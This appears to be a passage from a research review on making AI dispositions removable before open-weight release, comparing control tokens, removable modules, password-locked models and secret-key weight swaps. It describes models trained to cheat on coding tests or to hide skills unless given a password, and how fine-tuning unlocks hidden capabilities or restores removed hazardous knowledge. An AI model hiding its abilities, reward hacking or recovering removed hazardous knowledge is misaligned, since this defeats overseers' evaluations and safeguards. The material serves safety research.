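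An adapter is the easier way to add a disposition the model doesn't yet have. The developer freezes the model, trains the adapter on examples, and can detach it without affecting anything else. Adding a token requires more training of the shared weights or of another adapter, which risks creating unintended triggers. It can still take little data, as Africa and Holmes's removable word needed only a few thousand training examples.

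For a developer who plans ahead, control tokens usually take less work and compute to set up in pretraining, because they need no special training code and slow the model down less. Removable parameters take less work and compute when the developer is adding a new disposition to a finished model. A disposition that the finished model already has is harder to make adjustable with either method.

### When the wish to adjust comes late

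Control tokens work less well when introduced late in training. Korbak and colleagues found this for personal information, offensive text and style errors, whether the tokens started halfway through or nine-tenths of the way through. A model given the tokens early took ten rounds of hostile prompting to reveal as much personal information as a model given them late revealed after one.

Even the later start left 10% of the training data for conditional training, whereas earlier work cited by Korbak and colleagues used between 0.1% and 1.6% of the training budget for fine-tuning. A developer who adds tokens after pretraining would probably use a share closer to those. However, the experiment used models with only 124 million parameters, and larger models may learn what a new token means from less text.

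A later study suggests that the best time to start depends on how the developer uses the token. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They introduced Maini and colleagues' rewritten passages and refusals, with the warning tags in some models, at the start of training, after 20% of it, after 60%, or never. Until then, each model trained only on safe text.

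When the developer used the tags to steer the search away from harmful continuations, introducing the material at the start of training worked best for the base models, after instruction tuning, and after fine-tuning on mathematics problems. With ordinary sampling, which ignores the tags, the base and instruction-tuned models were safest when the material was introduced after 20% or 60% of training. After the mathematics fine-tuning, introducing it at 0% or 20% was better. Introducing it at the start did not visibly reduce general ability. That model averaged 37.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 36.1% for the model trained only on safe text.

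Sam and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell safe text from harmful text using the models' internal states. These classifiers worked better the earlier the material was introduced, especially when it included the tags. This may be why early tags are better for steering, since the search relies on the model detecting that a passage is turning harmful.

These results only partly apply to a developer with a finished model. Starting 60% of the way through training still left 240 billion tokens, and the models had not been trained on harmful text before that point, so they had fewer harmful tendencies to change. The safety tests also measured responses to harmful requests and prompts, which are not dispositions in the strict sense.

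Parameters offer another route. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to move knowledge that a pretrained model already has into parts they can remove. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token. It has five steps:

1. Count how often the router picks each expert on hazardous text and on general text. In every layer, copy the eight experts with the largest difference between the two, and scale the originals down to between 30% and 70% of their strength.
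2. Train on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can update only the copies and the router. General text runs without the copies and updates only the original experts and the router. Two extra loss terms teach the router to send hazardous text to the copies and general text elsewhere.
3. Remove the copies and apply a short unlearning procedure, which disrupts how the remaining experts respond to hazardous text.
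4. Put the copies back and carry out ordinary post-training.
5. Remove the copies again from the version meant for the public.

In four of their six tests, Jin and colleagues kept the copies frozen during the second step. The knowledge in those tests "moved" only in that the copies kept it while the originals lost it.

They tested three open models on biology and cybersecurity. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%, Qwen3.5 originally scored 83.2%, and after the third step it scored 80.8% with the copies attached and 32.4% without them. Without the copies, its score on a broad knowledge test also fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, with much of the loss in subjects close to biology. Removing the same number of experts at random from another of the models had almost no effect on its biology score, so the result depends on which experts are removed.

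Much of the initial drop came from the unlearning procedure. Removing the copies without unlearning left Qwen3.5 at 62.9%, while unlearning alone, applied to the original model, lowered the score to 41.6%. The benefit of adding the new experts was clearer after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with life-science material removed. The model that had only the unlearning returned to 78.8%, while the REX model without its copies rose to 42.8%. The REX score stayed lower partly because the copies were attached during fine-tuning and absorbed some of the relevant updates, which were then removed with them. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned without the copies, the score rose to 63.0%.

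REX takes little compute compared with pretraining. For biology, the second step used 273 million tokens on Qwen3.5, about 0.002% of the 15 trillion in Turner's estimate, and for cybersecurity it used about 12 million. The developer needs a collection of hazardous text but does not have to label the pretraining data. Adding eight experts to the 256 in each layer makes the model slightly larger but adds little computation, because the router still picks only eight for each token. These figures leave out the search for good settings, which differed between models and subjects.

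All of these results concern knowledge, and a disposition might be harder to move. Text about viruses has its own vocabulary, which helps the router recognize it. A tendency to cheat appears in ordinary code, and a dishonest solution may look like an honest one until the last few lines. The original experts also lose the hazardous knowledge partly because they train on general text that doesn't require it. If that text contains no opportunities to cheat, it doesn't train them to act honestly when one appears. A developer could try using transcripts of cheating as the target text and honest solutions to the same problems as the general text, but Jin and colleagues did not test anything like this.

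## Which method still works after the weights are released?

A company that runs a model on its own servers decides which token accompanies each request and which modules to attach. Once it publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them makes those decisions and can train the model further. Whether either method still works after that depends on whether the company wants to keep a disposition out of the released model or in it.

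### Keeping a disposition out or keeping one in

Suppose the company has studied a model that readily cheats on coding tests and now wants to publish a version that doesn't. If it has confined the disposition to designated parameters, it can delete them and publish the rest. Downloaders can't reattach a module they never received, so they get only as much of the disposition as leaked into the remaining parameters. Roland and colleagues suggest using GRAM this way, so that developers could delete the modules for dangerous subjects before release.

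With control tokens, the company has nothing comparable to delete. The shared weights still produce the bad behavior after the bad token, and that token is listed in the vocabulary released with the model. When Africa and Holmes removed their invented word from the vocabulary, the trait stayed in the other parameters. Downloaders can also reach such a disposition through unintended triggers, sometimes by accident. The company could train the model to ignore the token before release, as Gautam and colleagues did with inoculation prompts, but it would then have to test how easily further training brings the behavior back.

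If the company instead wants a good disposition to stay in the released model, neither method protects it. A downloader can leave out the token that makes a model honest or delete the module that does. For example, deleting the retain adapter from the 32-billion-parameter model that Ward and colleagues trained with GRAFT restores the model as it was before that training, including its readiness to cheat when told to.

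A wanted disposition is therefore safer in the shared weights, where no single part holds it. Even there, further training can weaken it, as happened to the values that Minder and colleagues instilled early. A company planning a release has reason to spread the dispositions it wants through the whole network and confine the ones it may want to delete to removable parameters.

### How well a password hides a capability

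A downloader who doesn't know the right token can try to train the model to behave as if the token were there. The clearest evidence on how well this works concerns capabilities. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to solve problems well only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models imitated a much weaker model's answers. For coding, a model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password.

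On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. A multiple-choice test of general knowledge took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. On one task, explaining what is wrong with a piece of code, the fine-tuned models stayed well below their performance with the password.

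The locked model probably recovers quickly because it has already learned the skill in full, so further training only has to change when the model uses it. This would also explain why demonstrations from one subject usually restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

The locks held better when the training examples were poor. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on demonstrations from a weaker model, the locked models outperformed the weaker one but often stayed far below the level they reach with the password. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to grade answers, recovered most of the skill at coding and at explaining faults. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model hardly ever produced a correct answer to reward. A password should therefore last longest for a skill that outsiders can't demonstrate and that the locked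 model almost never shows by chance.

All these models learned their skills first and the lock afterward, whereas conditional pretraining teaches both together. To imitate conditional pretraining, the researchers trained models with 18 million parameters from scratch on a toy task of applying a series of simple functions to four numbers. Models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked later, but the total was still small.

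A capability that a model hides for other reasons may be harder to unlock than the ones in these experiments, because the researchers had trained the models to do each task especially well with the password. But the results give a developer little reason to rely on a secret token once other people can train the model.

### How quickly removed knowledge comes back

Deleting parameters is meant to leave nothing to unlock. A relearning test checks whether it does.

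Shilov and colleagues ran this test on their 254-million-parameter Wikipedia models after removing biology. They trained each model on half biology and half other text until its loss on biology matched that of a model trained on every article. One comparison model had learned biology normally and then gone through RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a standard method for suppressing knowledge in a trained model.

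| Model | Biology tokens needed to catch up | Compared with strict filtering |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million | 0.14 |
| Weak filter | 85 million | 0.92 |
| Strict filter | 92 million | 1.00 |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 92 million | 1.00 |

The ordinary model's training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology. The model with its designated parameters deleted needed further training on about two-thirds of that amount, while the RMU model needed only about a tenth.

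Part of this resistance could come from general weakness, because the masked model was also slightly worse than the filtered models at other subjects. To check, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general knowledge was no better than the masked model's. In this comparison, the masked model needed about as much training to catch up on biology as the model with the weak filter. But its loss fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the biology was only superficially gone. A downloader with a small amount of biology text would benefit from that early drop, which the number of tokens needed for full recovery doesn't measure.

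The relearning test also used the strict settings, so it doesn't show how well removal would last under the looser ones. A company that wants to use the full model itself and publish a reduced one would prefer the looser settings, because they let the full model learn more biology.

Roland and colleagues also tested GRAM with much less relearning data. They trained the children's story models for 75 steps on 128 passages from each removed topic. Scores are compute ratios, so a score of 1 means the model is as good as an ordinary model trained on everything. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text.

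| Method | General stories | Removed topics | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Scores on the removed topics rose by about 0.09 for both GRAM and filtering, so deleting GRAM's modules left no more recoverable knowledge than filtering did. MaxEnt almost completely failed, since its scores on those topics returned to nearly the level of an ordinary model. The LoRA method had the lowest scores on removed topics, but it was also clearly worse at general stories, so some of its apparent advantage comes from being a weaker model overall.

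Models with 800 million parameters showed the same pattern for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. Relearning used about half a million tokens per subject, a little over 1% of the ordinary model's training data on that subject. Roland and colleagues stopped each run at its best result, so the scores reflect the most recovery that small sample allowed.

Resistance to relearning also grew with model size, up to 5 billion parameters, for both GRAM and filtering. But the relearning sample stayed at half a million tokens while the training data grew with the model, so the test was proportionally weaker for larger models. Roland and colleagues expect that a downloader with much more text or computing power could partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model.

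All of these results are about knowledge or other capabilities. They support deleting parameters over unlearning afterward, as do the results of REX, which moves knowledge out of a finished model.

### Why a filtered model is the practical limit

A model trained on perfectly filtered text has learned nothing directly from the unwanted material, but anyone who downloads it can still train it on that material. Deleting the parameters that store what a model learned from the material can at best make it equivalent to a model that never learned it, so Shilov and colleagues don't expect their method to do better than a perfect filter.

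A model could in principle resist new training even more strongly than this. Greenblatt and colleagues mention proposals for "self-destructing" models, which developers would build to make harmful fine-tuning harder. Neither control tokens nor gradient routing is designed to do this, so a masked model that seems harder to teach than a filtered one may just be worse at learning in general.

The limit applies to a perfect filter, and real filters miss things. When half the labels were missing, GRAM removed much more than filtering did. A company with incomplete labels might therefore publish a model that knows less about virology if it uses routing and deletion instead of filtering.

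Even after perfect removal, the model could still use information in its input. Someone who downloads the model can paste a virology textbook into the prompt, and the model may be able to use it. Earlier research found this weakness in models trained on filtered data, and Shilov and colleagues expect it in theirs.

### Hiding a capability in the arrangement of the weights

A company may want to publish one model but give only some users access to all of it. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes Tiered Language Models, in which everyone downloads the same weights and approved users also receive a small secret key. The company could instead publish the main model and send approved users a module, but then it would have to distribute and protect a large file.

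The key is a list of swaps. Each swap exchanges two attention heads in different layers, or a neuron in one layer with a neuron elsewhere. The rearranged parameters make up about 5% of the model. In a model with 650 million parameters, the key contains 5 swaps of attention heads and 2,742 swaps of neurons. The model runs in its public configuration unless the key is applied, which changes the model's computation by moving existing parameters to different places.

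Swapping parameters doesn't work on a finished model. When El Feghali and colleagues randomly swapped 5% of the parameters in Qwen3-8B, its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. The developer has to train both configurations together from the beginning.

Call the parameters that the key moves S, and the remaining 95% R. During pretraining, both configurations read the same public text, and each has its own loss, L_public and L_keyed. The updates follow these gradients:

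- for S: ∇L_keyed
- for R: ½ ∇L_public + ½ ∇L_keyed

The public configuration uses the parameters in S but doesn't influence how they change. It has to rely mainly on R to lower its loss, so later changes to S don't affect it much.

In the second stage, the developer freezes R and trains S on private data through the keyed configuration. Since the public configuration also contains S, the loss includes a penalty for changing its behavior:

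L(S) = L_private(S) + β · KL(public predictions before ‖ public predictions now)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The penalty strength, β, was 0.1.

Running both configurations at every training step would roughly double the compute needed for pretraining. Updating the keyed configuration only every 20 steps worked nearly as well and added about 5%. The public configuration also took about 6% more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same loss. Together, these increases would add about 11% to the compute, somewhat more than the penalty that Shilov and colleagues measured for general knowledge.

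El Feghali and colleagues estimate that the key for a model with 100 billion parameters would take up about 266 kilobytes, compared with 1.9 gigabytes for a LoRA adapter holding a similar amount of private training. They also built a model with three keys. The first gave access to German, the second to German and Turkish, and the third to German, Turkish and Spanish.

### What the tests of the key show

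The main experiments gave the keyed configuration three kinds of private training. After 4 billion tokens of Spanish, it predicted Spanish much better, while the public configuration didn't improve. Training on instructions and answers raised its win rate on an instruction-following test, judged by another model, from about 50% to more than 85%, while the public configuration's rate fell to about 15%. After training on 400 invented biographies, the keyed configuration had learned every fact in them, while the public one could recall none.

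El Feghali and colleagues then used the biographies to test what someone without the key could recover. They trained the public configuration on half of the biographies, and this recovered nothing about the other half, even after 100 passes through the data. They contrast this with password-locked models, which a few demonstrations could unlock.

The comparison is somewhat biased against passwords, because a demonstration of good coding shows the model what kind of answer to give on every coding problem, whereas one invented person's salary gives no clue to another's. It is more telling that the model learned the first half of the biographies no faster than a model that had never seen any of them. If the private training had made those facts easier to reach through the public configuration, the model should have learned them sooner. Repeating this test with Spanish would show whether the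 same holds for a general skill.

When El Feghali and colleagues applied random parts of the key, recall stayed close to zero until they had more than 90% of the swaps right. The private training tended to leave the rearranged neurons with smaller weights than the others. Using the sizes of the weights, the researchers could identify the rearranged parameters with an F1 score of about 54%, where 100% would mean finding all of them without any false alarms. Identifying these parameters doesn't reveal which ones to swap with which.

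The paper acknowledges that much remains untested. The largest model had 650 million parameters, and the experiments covered only three kinds of attack. The paper offers no mathematical proof of security and says that a determined attacker could search for the key more cleverly or combine several clues.

Tiered Language Models partly resemble each of the other methods. Their key, like a password, is a small secret that switches something on, but it never appears in the input, so no prompt can supply it. As in parameter-side localization, training confines the private material to chosen parameters, but those parameters stay in the model, and the public model needs them where they are.

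A capability locked behind a secret key is still in every downloaded copy of the model, which is a serious drawback for a company that wants it absent from the release. If one approved user leaks the key, anyone with the weights can use the capability, and the company can't recall the copies. A module removed before release could also leak if the company keeps a copy, but the company can destroy that copy if it has no further use for it.

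### Would a disposition come back faster?

A downloader may need much less data to make a model inclined to cheat than the large amount needed to teach it virology. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper, describes a reward-hacking version of GPT-4o produced by fine-tuning on 6,000 invented coding answers. Even at 1,000 tokens each, those answers would total 6 million tokens, less than a tenth of the biology text that the masked Wikipedia model needed. The comparison is rough because GPT-4o is far larger than that model and probably learns more from each example.

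*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) also uses deliberately small datasets to give models bad dispositions. One is meant to make a model agree with users who are wrong, although it contains only conversations in which the user is right and the model confirms it. If data like that can make a model too agreeable, someone who downloads the weights could unintentionally bring back a removed disposition.

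Deleting GRAFT's forget adapter also leaves the model's earlier knowledge of cheating in place, so further training would only have to make the model inclined to use it. Reinforcement learning did much the same with models that Berglund and colleagues had trained on text about a German-speaking chatbot.

A malicious user who downloads the weights may not need further training to make the model cheat, because even Ward and colleagues' model trained on perfectly filtered data often cheated when told to. Removing the disposition mainly protects people who don't want cheating, including those who fine-tune the model and never check for it. For those who fine-tune it, the question is whether ordinary fine-tuning brings the disposition back.

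Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models on answers from the weak model that the lock had taught them to imitate, and performance rose slightly on two of the four main tasks. Some of the hidden skill returned even though the training data did not demonstrate it. The experiment tested a capability, but a disposition tied to a token might also start to appear without its token after training that does not demonstrate it.

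The argument that a filtered model is the limit also applies less strictly to dispositions. A model can't know less than nothing about a subject, but training can go beyond removing its inclination to cheat and make it avoid cheating even when asked, as happened with the GRAFT model. This avoidance could make cheating harder to teach again, or it could disappear after a few examples.

Most tests of whether an unwanted disposition is gone rely on prompts. In their main experiments, Ward and colleagues measured cheating after ablation, with and without a prompt that asks for it, but didn't train the ablated model to cheat again. Africa and Holmes tried 21 prompts to see whether a deleted token's trait would return. These tests are weak evidence of how a released model will behave, because a model can resist every prompt on a list and still change quickly when trained.

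A relearning test for cheating could use models like the ones Ward and colleagues already have. Researchers would take a GRAFT model without its forget adapter, a model trained with an inoculation prompt and a model trained on perfectly filtered data. They would fine-tune each on the same examples of cheating and count how many it needed before it cheated as often as a model trained without any precautions. In a second run, they would fine-tune on ordinary coding examples and check whether cheating returned. If the GRAFT model needed far fewer examples of cheating than the filtered model, some of the disposition had probably remained in the retain adapter. If both needed only a few dozen, deleting the forget adapter would have worked as well as filtering, but the company would still have little protection against anyone willing to train the model.
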